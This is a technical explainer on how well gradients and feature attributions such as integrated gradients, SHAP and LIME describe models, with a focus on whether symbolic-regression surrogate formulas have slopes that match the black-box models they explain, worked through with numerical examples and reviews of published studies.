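In the concrete formula of de Franca and Aldeia, superplasticizer appears only inside the tanh term. For the 3-day-old example mix, the input to tanh is about 24, where the function is flat, so the sensitivity to superplasticizer is nearly zero. Yet removing all 3.6 kg of it makes the term zero and lowers the prediction by 5.79. Without the slag term, the predicted strength falls from 6.17 to 0.38.

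| Superplasticizer (kg) | Value of the term | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.53 | 8.77 |
| 1 | 5.52 | 1.96 |
| 2 | 5.79 | 0.00005 |
| 3.6 | 5.79 | 0 |

The sensitivity is zero, which correctly describes the effect of adding a little more superplasticizer to this mix. The 5.79 describes the effect of having 3.6 kg instead of none. It is an attribution because it compares the mix with a baseline.

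De Franca and Aldeia blur this distinction by calling the partial derivative "importance". Their second example mix is 56 days old, and its sensitivity to age is only 0.13 per day, compared with 3.60 for the 3-day-old mix. Further ageing would therefore change the second mix's predicted strength little, even though raising its age from 3 to 56 days adds 27.9.

Researchers call this flattening "saturation". A standard example, which *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) repeats, is a function that equals x up to 1 and stays at 1 afterwards. Its derivative at x = 2 is 0, although moving x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. Cai and Wunder (2024), in *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting*, make the same point with an S-shaped curve and attribute the failure to the lack of a reference point that represents the feature's absence.

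Langbein, Koenen and Wright (2025), in *Gradient-based Explanations for Deep Learning Survival Models*, classify the plain gradient as an output-sensitivity method. Such methods give "local importance tendencies" instead of actual attributions.

### Shortcuts that use a single gradient

One shortcut, Gradient×Input, multiplies each sensitivity by the feature's value. Langbein and colleagues explain that it is a linear approximation with zero as its implicit baseline, and is often inaccurate for strongly curved functions. For the superplasticizer, it gives 3.6 × 0 = 0.

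ECSEL's approximate attributions instead use the gradient at the baseline. When a score has several terms, Lumadjeng and colleagues approximate the contribution of feature j as

Gj(baseline) · (ln xj − ln baselinej)

where Gj is the log-gradient, which gives the score's rate of change for proportional changes in the feature. The result describes a particular patient, but the slope in it comes from somewhere else. For the cancer score, with every feature at 1 in the baseline, the log-gradient for tumour size is 1.12. At the patient with a size of 3, it is 11.31.

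That patient's score exceeds the baseline score by 6.53. The approximate contributions are 1.23 for size, 0 for the biomarker level and 0.53 for irregularity, which together account for only 27 per cent of the difference. Lumadjeng and colleagues illustrate the method with a patient much closer to the baseline, at (1.4, 1.4, 1.2), but the contributions still add up to only 0.82, while the actual difference is 1.17. If a score has only one term, however, its logarithm splits exactly into one contribution per feature.

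The gradient at the baseline wouldn't help with the superplasticizer either, because the sensitivity is also zero at 0 kg and all of the change happens in between.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), use the sensitivities along the whole straight line from a baseline b to the case x. The attribution to feature j is

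(xj − bj) × (average of ∂f/∂xj along the line)

The attributions add up to f(x) − f(b), a property called completeness. If only one feature differs from the baseline, that feature receives the entire difference. The superplasticizer therefore gets 5.79 when the baseline is the same mix without it.

In the running example, f is 0.5 at the baseline (1, 1) and 17.36 higher at (4, 2). The attribution to x1 is 16.11, of which 10 ln(4) comes from the logarithm and 2.25 from the product. The attribution to x2 is the remaining 1.25.

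If we choose (8, 2) as the baseline, where f is 28.79, x1 gets an attribution of −10.93 and x2 gets 0. The sensitivity to x1 at (4, 2) is 3.5 in both cases. The attribution is negative because x1 is lower than in the baseline, so it doesn't mean that raising x1 would lower the output.

The baseline also has to make sense for the data. An all-zero baseline, common for images, can't be used with the concrete formula because the formula takes the logarithm of a ratio of ingredients. Langbein and colleagues warn that in medicine a laboratory value of zero may indicate a specific condition rather than missing information. They average integrated gradients over baselines drawn from the data, which approximates the next method.

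### SHAP

SHAP, from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), assigns each feature a Shapley value. In the common version, we start with the average prediction over a set of background cases. We then fix the features one at a time at their values in the case being explained, letting the remaining features vary as they do in the background data, and record how much each step changes the average prediction. A feature's Shapley value is the average of its changes over all possible orders.

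Suppose the background cases are (1, 2), (4, 2), (4, 6) and (10, 2). Their average prediction is 19.44, and f(4, 2) is 17.86. If we fix x1 at 4 first, the average rises to 19.86, and fixing x2 at 2 then lowers it to 17.86. If we fix x2 first, the average falls to 17.44, and fixing x1 then raises it to 17.86. In both orders, x1 contributes 0.43 and x2 contributes −2.

| Measure at (4, 2) | x1 | x2 |
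|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 3.5 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients from (1, 1) | 16.11 | 1.25 |
| Integrated gradients from (8, 2) | −10.93 | 0 |
| SHAP with four background cases | 0.43 | −2 |

All four rows are correct. Raising x2 raises the output, so its sensitivity is positive. In this case x2 is below its average of 3, which lowers the prediction relative to the background, so its SHAP value is negative.

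Integrated gradients and SHAP can disagree even with the same baseline. For x1² x2, with a baseline of (0, 0) and a case at (1, 1), integrated gradients assign 2/3 to x1 and 1/3 to x2, while SHAP assigns 1/2 to each. The output is zero unless both features are present, so there is no obvious way to tell from the formula which split is right.

Both methods have uniqueness theorems, but these don't settle the question either. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* proves that only one additive explanation satisfies its three conditions: the attributions add up to the prediction, an absent feature gets zero attribution, and a feature's attribution never falls when its contributions stay the same or grow. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the theorem assumes a value function, the rule for what to predict when only some features are known, and that the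 choice of this function affects the attributions.

Researchers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims for integrated gradients. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives new proofs from different sets of conditions. A uniqueness theorem justifies a method only for someone who wants the theorem's conditions to hold.

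### When a local explanation is informative

So far we have assumed that the reader can see the formula, but often the reader gets only a prediction and an explanation of it. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) study what such a reader can conclude about the model's other predictions.

Their definition of an informative explanation starts with the set of all models the person considers possible. The prediction narrows this set to the models that give the same output for the case. The explanation narrows it again, to those that would also receive the same explanation. The explanation is informative if, with positive probability over a random sample of other cases, it rules out some combination of outputs on the sample that was still possible after the prediction.

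If a model is linear, its prediction of 17.86 at (4, 2) and its gradient of (3.5, 2) there determine the entire model. But if the model can also have tiny smooth wiggles around a linear trend, the trend's slope can't be inferred from the gradient at one point. For example, adding 0.01 sin(1000(x1 − 4)) to a model changes its output by at most 0.01, but raises its sensitivity to x1 at x1 = 4 by 10.

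Günther and colleagues prove the same for much larger classes:

| The model could be | Gradient |
|---|---|
| Any differentiable function | Uninformative |
| Any function with a continuous gradient of limited size | Uninformative |
| Any polynomial | Uninformative |
| A polynomial of limited degree with limited coefficients | Informative |
| A function whose gradient is limited in size and in how fast it changes | Informative |

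The proof of the negative results takes any model that fits the prediction and changes it in a tiny region around the case to give it the required gradient. The region can be small enough to miss every case in the sample, so the gradient rules out no behaviour on the sample. The proof fails if the gradient can change only at a limited rate, because a different gradient at the case then affects the model across a whole neighbourhood.

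That limit on the rate of change is essentially the M in the Taylor bound. Knowing only that the sensitivity at (4, 2) is 3.5 does not limit what the output at (5, 2) could be. If we also know that the second derivative in x1 is at most 0.625 in size between the two points, the output must lie within 0.313 of 21.36, as the actual value of 21.09 does.

Knowing that the model is a short formula doesn't limit its second derivative. The wiggle above is a short formula whose second derivative reaches 10,000.

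SHAP has a similar problem with decision trees. It is uninformative if the trees can be arbitrarily deep, even for a sum of one-feature trees, where it exactly recovers each feature's contribution. It becomes informative when the depth has a known limit. SHAP can also depend on predictions for cases that never occur. For example, if two features are always equal in the data, SHAP still uses predictions for inputs where they differ. Günther and colleagues show that, for one class of step functions, this makes SHAP uninformative about the cases that do occur.

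The negative results for gradients and SHAP still hold for any finite number of explained cases, because a sufficiently flexible model can meet each requirement in its own tiny region.

These results concern what a person can rule out with certainty. A gradient could still make some models much less likely, a possibility Günther and colleagues leave to future work. They also say that uninformative explanations can be useful for exploring data or finding bugs. An explanation counts as informative if it rules out even a few outputs very close to the case, so an informative explanation may still be too weak for the decision at hand.

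### Impossibility theorems for attributions

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* whether an attribution can show how the model would respond if a feature changed. Their main theorem covers attribution methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average baseline prediction. It is linear if, when applied to a sum of one-feature functions, it gives each feature the attribution it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties, but the theorem doesn't cover the plain gradient.

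Suppose someone uses an attribution to decide whether a model's output rises or falls with a feature near the case. The decision has one worst-case accuracy among models whose output rises and another among models whose output falls. By the theorem, these two accuracies add up to at most 1 for sufficiently flexible models, which is no better than tossing a coin.

These attributions also depend on the model's behaviour at the baseline, which may be far from the point being explained. With the baseline (8, 2), the attribution to x1 at (4, 2) is f(4, 2) − f(8, 2) = −10.93. If we changed the model only near (8, 2), so that it predicted 0 there, the attribution would become 17.86, even though the model's behaviour near (4, 2) would be unchanged.

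The theorem concerns the worst case, but Bilodeau and colleagues also give an average result for a simple family of models, ax² − x and its versions with higher powers. They draw a from a standard normal distribution and explain the prediction at x = 1. The attribution's sign differs from the derivative's between 25 and 50 per cent of the time.

The stated condition is that the average of x² over the baseline lies between 1/2 and 1, but the result also needs a condition on the average of x. The signs disagree 31 per cent of the time if the baseline is −0.8 or 0.8 with equal probability, but only 2 per cent of the time if it is always 0.8, even though the average of x² is 0.64 in both cases.

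Experiments with real data suggest that the problem isn't limited to contrived models. Bilodeau and colleagues trained neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They tested whether explanations could be used to tell which way it was better to change a feature, and to tell whether the output was unusually responsive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. The plain gradient and two other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but on images they were no better than guessing.

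The gradient is reliable for small enough changes. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it can perfectly distinguish models that respond to a tiny change from models that barely respond, while complete and linear methods cannot. How tiny the change must be depends on the model, a limitation Günther and colleagues also found.

### What having the whole formula changes

Both sets of results assume that the reader can't inspect the model. If the reader has the formula, only one model is possible and there are no others for a gradient to rule out, so the gradient is uninformative by Günther and colleagues' definition. Although the derivative 10/x1 + 0.5 x2 follows from f, writing it out still saves the reader from working out how f responds to x1.

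A formula also lets us settle questions that would otherwise take many evaluations. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing a black box by changing its inputs and observing its outputs. In their example with ten features, it takes about 20,000 evaluations to detect whether a 5 per cent change in the features can move the output by more than 1 per cent, with a detection rate of over 90 per cent, provided the model's slope has a known limit. With f, the interval bounds computed earlier are enough to show that raising x1 raises the output throughout a region.

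Patients, customers and managers may never see the formula, but an analyst who has it can make a reported sensitivity more useful by adding a range and an error bound. For f, the report could read: "At (4, 2), the output rises by about 3.5 per unit of x1. For increases of up to 1, this rate overstates the change by at most 0.313." Günther and colleagues similarly suggest adding information about the model's complexity to explanations.

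If the formula is a surrogate for a black box, this bound applies only to the formula. The black box could have small fluctuations that the formula smooths over, and checking its gradient at a finite number of points can't rule them out without a known limit on its curvature.

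## Whether the formula's gradient matches the gradient of the model it explains

A surrogate's sensitivities describe the black box only if the two models' gradients match, but researchers usually test only whether the outputs match, as the following three papers do. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) defines fidelity as the average squared difference between the two models' outputs over a stated distribution of inputs. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) uses the square root of such an average, computed over 50,000 artificial cases near the one being explained. In *SymTorch*, Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026) extend LIME, which fits a linear model to the black box's outputs around a single case, by fitting a short formula instead. Their version beats LIME on predictive metrics across eight benchmarks.

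### Close values, distant slopes

Deka, Liu and Sycara (2022), in *ARC*, a paper on training robots to imitate an expert, prove that close values guarantee nothing about slopes. Take any differentiable function g, a small number e, a large number D and a point x0, and define

ĝ(x) = g(x) + e sin(b(x − x0)), with b = 2D/e

A sine stays between −1 and 1, so the two functions never differ by more than e. The derivative of the added term is e b cos(b(x − x0)). At x0 the cosine is 1, so the slopes there differ by e b = 2D, however small e is.

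The earlier wiggle, 0.01 sin(1000(x1 − 4)), is the case with e = 0.01 and D = 5. With D = 10, b is 2,000, so the values still differ by at most 0.01, but the slopes differ by 20 at x0. If we add this faster wiggle, centered at x1 = 4, to the running example, f = 10 ln(x1) + 0.5 x1 x2, the output at (4, 2) stays at 17.86, but the sensitivity to x1 rises from 3.5 to 23.5. Half a wavelength later, at x1 = 4.0016, the sensitivity is −16.5.

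Deka and colleagues also found a milder version of the problem in a toy driving simulation. They trained neural networks in two ways to estimate the total reward that follows an action. After 600 passes through the data, both methods estimated the reward accurately, but one had a clearly more accurate gradient. That method computed the immediate reward from its known formula and learned only the rest, so part of its gradient was exact.

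### Conditions that restore a bound

A ripple this small can change the slope so much only because it bends sharply, with a second derivative that reaches e b² = 40,000. If we can limit the curvature, close values do imply close slopes.

Let d be the formula's output minus the black box's output as one feature changes and the others stay fixed. Suppose we test both models at two values of the feature, a distance s apart, and d is at most e in size at each. Suppose also that the second derivative of d is at most M in size between them. For any x between the two values, a Taylor expansion gives

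d(right) − d(left) = s · d′(x) + remainder

The remainder is at most M s²/2 in size and the left-hand side is at most 2e, so

|d′(x)| ≤ 2e/s + M s/2

A wider spacing shrinks the first term, because the same error in values over a longer distance allows less error in slope, but it increases the second, because the slope can change more over that distance. A spacing of 2√(e/M) gives the smallest bound, 2√(e M).

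M is at most the sum of the limits on the two models' second derivatives. In the running example, the formula's second derivative in x1 is at most 0.625 in absolute value for x1 ≥ 4. If the black box has the same limit, M is at most 1.25. If their outputs also agree within 0.01 at x1 = 4 and x1 = 4.18, their slopes at 4 differ by at most 0.22, so the black box's sensitivity there is between 3.28 and 3.72. For the ripple, M = 40,000, and even the best spacing gives a bound of 40, twice the actual error of 20.

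To cover a whole region, we need dense samples. Bian and Xie (2026), in *Why and When Neural Networks Improve Local Approximation in Optimization*, assume that the two gradients agree within ε at every sample and that no point in the region is further than r from a sample. They also assume that the gradients change by at most L1 and L2 per unit of distance. Then, everywhere in the region,

gradient error ≤ ε + (L1 + L2) r

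The proof compares any point with its nearest sample. Between the two, the black box's gradient changes by at most L1 r and the surrogate's by at most L2 r. The two gradients differ by at most ε at the sample, so they differ by at most ε + (L1 + L2) r at the point. With ε = 0.1, r = 0.1 and L1 = L2 = 0.625, this bound is 0.225.

This bound assumes that the gradients already match at the samples, so a good fit to the values is not enough to use it. Bian and Xie call their assumptions strong. A limit on how fast the gradient changes is rarely available for a trained network, and none exists for a decision tree because its output jumps. Checking for gaps between samples also takes a lot of computation in more than a few dimensions. With ten features, a grid of ten values per feature has ten billion points.

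### A benchmark with known gradients

Aldeia and de França tested explanations on 100 physics equations whose gradients are known. They generated 1,000 noise-free training cases from each equation and trained ten kinds of model, including linear regression, random forests, neural networks and two symbolic regression programs. The two programs were ITEA, which searches only for sums of transformed products, and Operon, which searches expression trees more freely. They then explained each fitted model at 30 test cases and compared the results with explanations of the true equation produced by the same methods.

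When the data has no noise, each equation in the benchmark acts as a black box whose gradient we can write down, and a formula fitted to its outputs is a surrogate. The benchmark therefore measures gradient fidelity, which is how closely the surrogate's gradient matches the black box's.

Aldeia and de França used two scores, cosine similarity and normalised squared error. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two lists of numbers. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. It doesn't depend on size, so (3.5, 2) and (7, 4) have a similarity of 1 even though the second list is double the first. Normalised squared error, which divides the squared differences by the spread of the true importances across features, does depend on size.

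ITEA and Operon made the most accurate predictions. Their explanations were also the closest to the true ones with every explanation method except LIME. For explanations of single cases, almost every combination of model and method had a median cosine similarity near 1.

Exact recovery accounts for some of this success. At least one of the two programs returned the true equation for about 42 per cent of the problems, and the true equation necessarily has the right gradient. ITEA also had an advantage because almost half of the equations fit its restricted form. The results are therefore less informative about formulas that only approximate a black box, as most surrogates do.

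### How much a cosine near 1 is worth

The benchmark includes a control that ranks the features by importance at random. On the global comparison, which averages importance over many cases, these random rankings had a median cosine of about 0.85.

The score is high because most of the global importances are never negative, and the cosine between two lists without negative numbers cannot be below zero. Suppose the true importances of two features are 3 and 1. Ranking them correctly, as 2 and 1, gives a cosine of 0.99, and ranking them in the wrong order, as 1 and 2, still gives 0.71. Guessing the order at random would average 0.85.

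The median cosine also did not separate linear regression from Operon. It was 0.99 for linear regression's global partial effects and 0.98 for Operon's, even though linear regression was among the three least accurate kinds of model and its gradient is the same at every point. The squared error, however, was much larger for the linear models.

The global cosines cannot show whether partial effects and SHAP give the correct sign for each feature's effect, because both methods take absolute values before averaging. Aldeia and de França nonetheless conclude from these cosines that most combinations can indicate the correct sign. The cosines for single cases are better evidence because they are computed from signed values.

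### Four harder problems

Aldeia and de França also ran four problems that symbolic regression researchers use as difficult tests. The table gives medians for the two programs, and its gradient columns compare partial derivatives at single cases.

| Problem | Program | Mean absolute error of values | Gradient cosine | Squared gradient error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pagie-1 | ITEA | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
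| Pagie-1 | Operon | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.00 |
| Vladislavleva-4 | ITEA | 1.41 | 0.87 | 0.45 |
| Vladislavleva-4 | Operon | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| Korns-11 | ITEA | 7.67 | −0.07 | 9.0 × 10^14 |
| Korns-11 | Operon | 7.26 | 0.05 | 1.25 |
| Korns-12 | ITEA | 0.92 | 0.00 | 5.6 × 10^17 |
| Korns-12 | Operon | 0.88 | 0.00 | 3.20 |

The squared gradient errors are normalised only for the two Korns problems.

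On Pagie-1, Operon fitted the values almost perfectly, with a squared error of 0.00, but its gradients had a cosine similarity of only 0.85 with the true ones. The equation is 1/(1 + x^(−4)) + 1/(1 + y^(−4)), which is nearly flat except near the axes. At (4, 3) its gradient is (0.004, 0.016). If a formula's slope in x is 0.01 too high there, the cosine falls to 0.89, although an error that small would rarely affect a decision. The close fit suggests that much of Operon's shortfall comes from small slope errors like this one. Such errors could still lead a reader to rank the two features' sensitivities in the wrong order.

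ITEA's gradients on Pagie-1 were right, but its SHAP values had a median cosine similarity of −0.61 with the true SHAP values. A good score for one explanation method therefore doesn't guarantee a good score for another, even on the same formula.

On Vladislavleva-4, Operon's formula had the smaller average error in its values and smaller errors in its slopes, but its gradient directions were less accurate. The Vladislavleva-4 equation also flattens out away from its single peak. Cosine similarity weights nearly flat and steep points equally, while squared error gives most weight to steep points, so both are worth reporting.

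Korns-11 is 6.87 + 11 cos(7.23x³), and its four other features have no effect. The features run from −50 to 10. At x = −30 the cosine completes a wave every 0.0003 units, but the 1,000 cases are on average 0.06 apart, so nearly 190 waves fit between neighbouring cases. No program could recover the slope from such data without guessing the equation. Both programs also predicted the values less accurately than a constant prediction of 6.87, which would give a mean absolute error of about 7.0.

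ITEA and Operon had similar errors in values, but ITEA's gradient error was about 10^15 and Operon's was 1.25. Aldeia and de França print a formula found by ITEA that shows how this happens. It adds nine cosines with small coefficients, including 0.137 cos(y z² w⁴/v). Like the ripple of Deka and colleagues, that term can change the output by only a little, at most 0.274, but its slope in w can reach 400 million at y = z = w = −30 and v = 1.

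The printed formula may belong to Korns-12 rather than Korns-11. A least-squares fit with a constant would have the same average as the outcomes, but the formula's output never exceeds 3.4, while the outcomes of Korns-11 average about 7. The outcomes of Korns-12 average about 2, which would suit the formula's constant of 2.118. The term's slope is just as extreme in either case, because the features have the same range in both problems.

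### Symbolic Pursuit against LIME and SHAP

*Learning outside the Black-Box* compares Symbolic Pursuit with LIME and SHAP on a black box that is a linear function of three features. Symbolic Pursuit's formulas apply special functions to weighted sums of features. Each run draws three coefficients between 1 and 10 and scales the coefficient vector to length 1. The paper treats these coefficients as the correct importances at every point and scales each method's estimates to the same length. Over 100 runs with 30 test points each, the mean squared error was 0.02 for Symbolic Pursuit and 0.66 for both LIME and SHAP.

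The comparison is unfair to SHAP, which reports contributions, not slopes. For a linear model, a feature's SHAP value is its coefficient times the difference between the feature's value and its average. With coefficients of 1/3, 2/3 and 2/3, averages of 0.5, and a case at (0.9, 0.6, 0.4), the SHAP values are 0.133, 0.067 and −0.067. These values are correct, since dividing each one by the feature's difference from its average gives back the coefficient.

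Correct SHAP values would score about 0.66. The test features are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so every test point has an equally likely mirror image at which all three SHAP values have the opposite sign. The cosine between the SHAP values and the coefficients is therefore 0 on average. When both vectors are scaled to length 1, an average cosine of 0 gives an average squared distance of 2, or 0.67 per coefficient.

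LIME's identical score is harder to explain, since fitting a line to a linear function should recover its slopes almost exactly. A likely reason is that LIME's software by default sorts each feature into ranges and reports the effect of being in one range instead of the others, which is also a contribution rather than a slope.

A better baseline is to rate all three features as equally important, which would score about 0.05 on this test. Symbolic Pursuit's average of 0.02 improves on that, but it is not a 33-fold improvement on its rivals. The standard deviation of its score was 0.05, more than twice the average, so some runs probably did much worse.

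### Five datasets and one wine

On real data, *Learning outside the Black-Box* reports fit as R², the share of variance a model reproduces. The table shows the results for neural networks on five datasets.

| Dataset | Network's fit to outcomes | Formula's fit to network | Formula's fit to outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine quality | 0.179 | 0.964 | 0.179 |
| Yacht resistance | 0.426 | 0.978 | 0.413 |
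| Boston housing | 0.681 | 0.952 | 0.660 |
| Energy efficiency | 0.926 | 0.988 | 0.918 |
| Concrete strength | 0.538 | 0.988 | 0.533 |

The results for support vector machines were similar, and the lowest fit to the black box was 0.904, again on wine. The formulas fit weak models as closely as strong ones, which is what a surrogate should do.

These scores compare outputs, so a formula can score well even when its slopes are considerably wrong. A fit of 0.964 leaves 3.6 per cent of the variance unexplained. Suppose the black box rises in a straight line as a feature goes from 0 to 1, and the formula adds one full sine wave across that range, just large enough to account for the 3.6 per cent. The formula's slope is then wrong by up to 49 per cent. With two waves, it is wrong by up to 97 per cent, which makes the formula almost flat in places.

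The paper also compares the formula's sensitivities for one wine with LIME's explanation of the network. These sensitivities are the weights of a linear approximation to the formula near that wine. Alcohol, sulphates and pH are the most important features in both. Free and total sulphur dioxide are also important in LIME's explanation, but not in the formula.

The disagreement alone cannot show which method is right. LIME fits a line over a neighbourhood, so its result could differ from the slope at the wine even if both methods worked perfectly. A finite difference on the network, which takes two evaluations per feature, could show whether the formula's gradient matches the network's at that wine.

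*Learning outside the Black-Box* also reads interactions, such as the one between fixed acidity and alcohol, from the formula's second-order terms. These need even more caution because the network used scikit-learn's default settings, which make its output a set of linear pieces. Inside each piece, all second derivatives are zero. The formula may still correctly describe how the network's output curves over a large change in the inputs, but its second derivatives at the wine cannot match the network's.

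### Fitting the formula to gradients

The most direct remedy is to include derivatives in the error that the search minimises:

error = average squared difference in outputs + λ × average squared difference in gradients

Fitting the formula to both the model's outputs and its slopes is called Sobolev training. The weight λ sets the search's tradeoff between accuracy in the outputs and accuracy in the slopes.

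*Symbolic Regression Diagnostics of 1D Lyman Alpha Forest Emulator* (2026) shows why comparing the formula's gradient with the model's can be necessary. The black box is an emulator, a fast statistical model that replaces slow simulations of how hydrogen between galaxies absorbs light from distant quasars. The researchers used PySR to fit a separate formula for each of eleven physical parameters. Most of the variation in the outputs came from two other inputs, the scale of the structures and the resolution. As a result, 6 of the 11 formulas from short searches did not contain their parameter. Those formulas gave it a sensitivity of exactly zero, however well they fitted the outputs.

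Repeating the search with a new random seed helped find formulas that contained the parameter, but those formulas could still have inaccurate derivatives. Where repetition was not enough, the researchers added the derivative term, using gradients from the emulator. Formulas for nine of the eleven parameters then met the study's limit of 0.25 on gradient error. The exceptions were the Hubble parameter and one that describes the energy released by active galaxies.

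### Fitting to the direction of the gradient

A classifier poses an additional problem, because its output may be a complicated function φ of the simple quantity g that separates the classes. By the chain rule, the gradient of φ(g) is φ′(g) times the gradient of g. If φ always increases, the two gradients point the same way everywhere. Wetzel (2024) therefore fits only the gradient's direction in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Regression Gradients*.

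The method first trains a network and removes its final S-shaped function, because that function flattens the gradient wherever the network is confident. It then computes the gradient at each remaining data point and scales it to a length of 1. Finally, PySR's search engine looks for a formula whose scaled gradients match the network's, without comparing their outputs.

Wetzel tested this on six artificial problems with two to six features and reports that it recovered the exact form of the true quantity in four and a good approximation in the other two. In one of these two, the classes meet where

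x1 x2 / ((x3 − x4)² + (x5 − x6)²) = 1

The search returned this fraction's numerator minus its denominator. Wetzel suggests that the program learned a Taylor approximation of the division. A simpler explanation is that the ratio and the difference fit the class labels equally well. The ratio is 1 exactly where the difference is 0, so both describe the same boundary, and their gradients point the same way there.

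Away from the boundary, the two differ in how sensitive they are to the bottom relative to the top. Where the top is four times the bottom, this relative sensitivity is four times as large for the ratio as for the difference. A formula recovered in this way is therefore most trustworthy near the boundary, and Wetzel leaves open why a network should represent the right quantity far from it.

Scaling also discards the size of the gradient. For the running example, (3.5, 2) becomes (0.87, 0.50). This still shows that f is 1.75 times as sensitive to x1 as to x2, but not how much the output changes. To recover the size, an analyst also has to fit φ, which is much easier because φ has only one input.

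### When someone acts on the surrogate

Gradient errors matter most when someone uses the surrogate to choose an action. An optimiser working on the surrogate stops where the surrogate's gradient is zero. The black box's gradient at that point has the same size as the gradient error, so a large error means the optimiser has stopped in the wrong place. Yao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Derivative-Informed Fourier Neural Operator*, prove a related result for optimisation with physical simulations. Their bound on the error of the chosen solution adds the surrogate's error in outputs to its error in derivatives. They also find that training neural networks on both outputs and derivatives gives more accurate surrogates from the same number of simulations.

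Bian and Xie measured the effect on 117 optimisation problems, also with neural-network surrogates. They used the surrogate to generate steps and kept a step only if it improved the true objective enough. When the training error included gradients, 70.3 per cent of the steps passed this check, compared with 14.8 per cent when it did not.

The results also depended on how the optimiser used the surrogate. Without the surrogate, the optimiser solved 67 of the problems to high accuracy. It solved 84 when it checked the surrogate's proposals against the true objective, but only 65 when the surrogate's gradient replaced its own gradient estimate. When Bian and Xie added the same surrogate to a stronger optimiser, the number solved fell from 88 to 86. An analyst who uses a formula's gradient to suggest a change can take a similar precaution by checking the suggestion with a run of the black box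 on the changed case before relying on it.

### What derivative data cost

Gradient matching requires the black box's gradients. For a neural network, automatic differentiation provides them with little computation. If the analyst can only submit inputs and read outputs, finite differences take two evaluations per feature at each point, which the analyst could have used to evaluate the model at new points.

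In *Sparse-grids-like surrogate models enhanced with gradient information*, Bressan, Imperatore and colleagues (2026) work out this trade-off for polynomials in one variable. Fitting a polynomial of a given degree takes a fixed number of pieces of data, which can be values at many points, or values and slopes at half as many. With the best placement of points, the guaranteed error in the values is twice as large when slopes are used. Slopes therefore improve the fit to the values only if they take less computation than new values, or are accurate enough to justify the computation. In many simulations they take little, because the program can reuse most of the work it did for the value. These results concern errors in values, and an analyst who wants to report sensitivities has a further reason to compute slopes.

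Two other approaches need no derivatives. In *Decomposable Neural Symbolic Regression*, Morales and Sheppard (2025) query the black box along lines where only one feature changes, and repeat this with the other features fixed at different values. In the running example, such a line gives 10 ln(x1) + x1 when x2 is 2, and 10 ln(x1) + 3 x1 when x2 is 6. Both have the form c1 ln(x1) + c2 x1 + c3, with c3 = 0. Their method looks for the form that all the lines for a feature share, then merges the forms for the different features into one formula. A formula that leaves out a weak feature would fail at this stage, because that feature causes all the variation along its own line.

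*Teaching the Teacher* (2025) instead changes the neural network, controlling its smoothness before fitting a formula to it. A smoother network has less curvature, which lowers M in the bound on the slope error. The formula then explains the smoother network, so this helps only if that network is the one in use.

### Testing the gradient on held-out points

Whichever method produced the formula, we can test its gradient at points that were not used to fit it. These points should come from the region where the analyst will report sensitivities. At each point, we compare the formula's partial derivative for each feature with that of the black box. If we estimate the black box's derivatives with central differences, 100 test points and ten features require 2,000 evaluations of the black box.

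A convenient summary for one feature is the sum of the squared slope errors divided by the sum of the black box's squared slopes. A formula with perfect slopes scores 0, and one whose slopes are all zero scores 1. A linear regression scored the same way is also a useful control, because linear models did well on the benchmark's cosines.

The surrogate that Abroshan and colleagues fitted to e^(−3x0 + x1) shows that even a good summary can hide large errors. The table adds two more points to the earlier comparison at x0 = 0.5, keeping x1 at 0.5.

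| x0 | True value | Surrogate's value | True slope in x0 | Surrogate's slope in x0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.221 | 1.257 | −3.66 | −4.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.368 | 0.369 | −1.10 | −0.98 |
| 0.9 | 0.111 | 0.167 | −0.33 | −0.20 |

The summary score over these three points looks excellent at 0.02, even though the surrogate's slope at x0 = 0.9 is 39 per cent too small. That error has little effect on the score because the slopes at 0.1 are much steeper. If someone will use the sensitivity of a single case, the analyst should report the error in the part of the range where that case lies.

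The size of the finite-difference step also affects the result of the test. Suppose the black box is the running example with the ripple added. Its derivative in x1 at (4, 2) is 23.5, so a test with a tiny step would reject the formula's derivative of 3.5. With a step of 0.1 on each side, the black box's average slope is 3.41, and the formula passes. If the decision is whether to raise x1 by about 0.1, the wider step is the relevant one, because the ripple can change the black box's response to that increase by at most 0.02.

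Aldeia and de França's benchmark includes a score, infidelity, that an analyst can adapt to test several features at once. To compute it, the analyst changes all the features by random amounts, multiplies each change by that feature's importance and adds the results. The score is the squared difference between this sum and the actual change in the model's output, averaged over many random changes. Aldeia and de França apply it to a model and that model's own explanation. If we take the importances from the formula's gradient and the change in output from the black box, it tests the surrogate. Each random change needs only one new evaluation, however many features there are. A poor score can come from curvature as well as from a wrong gradient, so it helps to compute the score for the formula's own outputs too. If the formula's gradient predicts the formula's changes well but the black box's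 badly, the two models respond differently to the same changes.

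## How sensitivities change with the choice of formula and with noisy data

A symbolic regression program usually returns several formulas that fit the data about equally well, and each has its own gradient. Noise in the data also makes the constants in every formula uncertain, so a single sensitivity from one formula doesn't show how much the value depends on the choice of formula or on the noise.

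### The accuracy-complexity front

PySR keeps a formula only if it fits better than every simpler formula found so far. The resulting list is called the accuracy-complexity front, or Pareto front. *Symbolic Regression Diagnostics of 1D Lyman-α Forest Emulator* (Behmer, Ho et al., 2026), the hydrogen absorption study from the previous section, describes one front with 18 formulas. The simplest has one node and an error of 31.7, and the longest has 20 nodes and an error of 0.0024.

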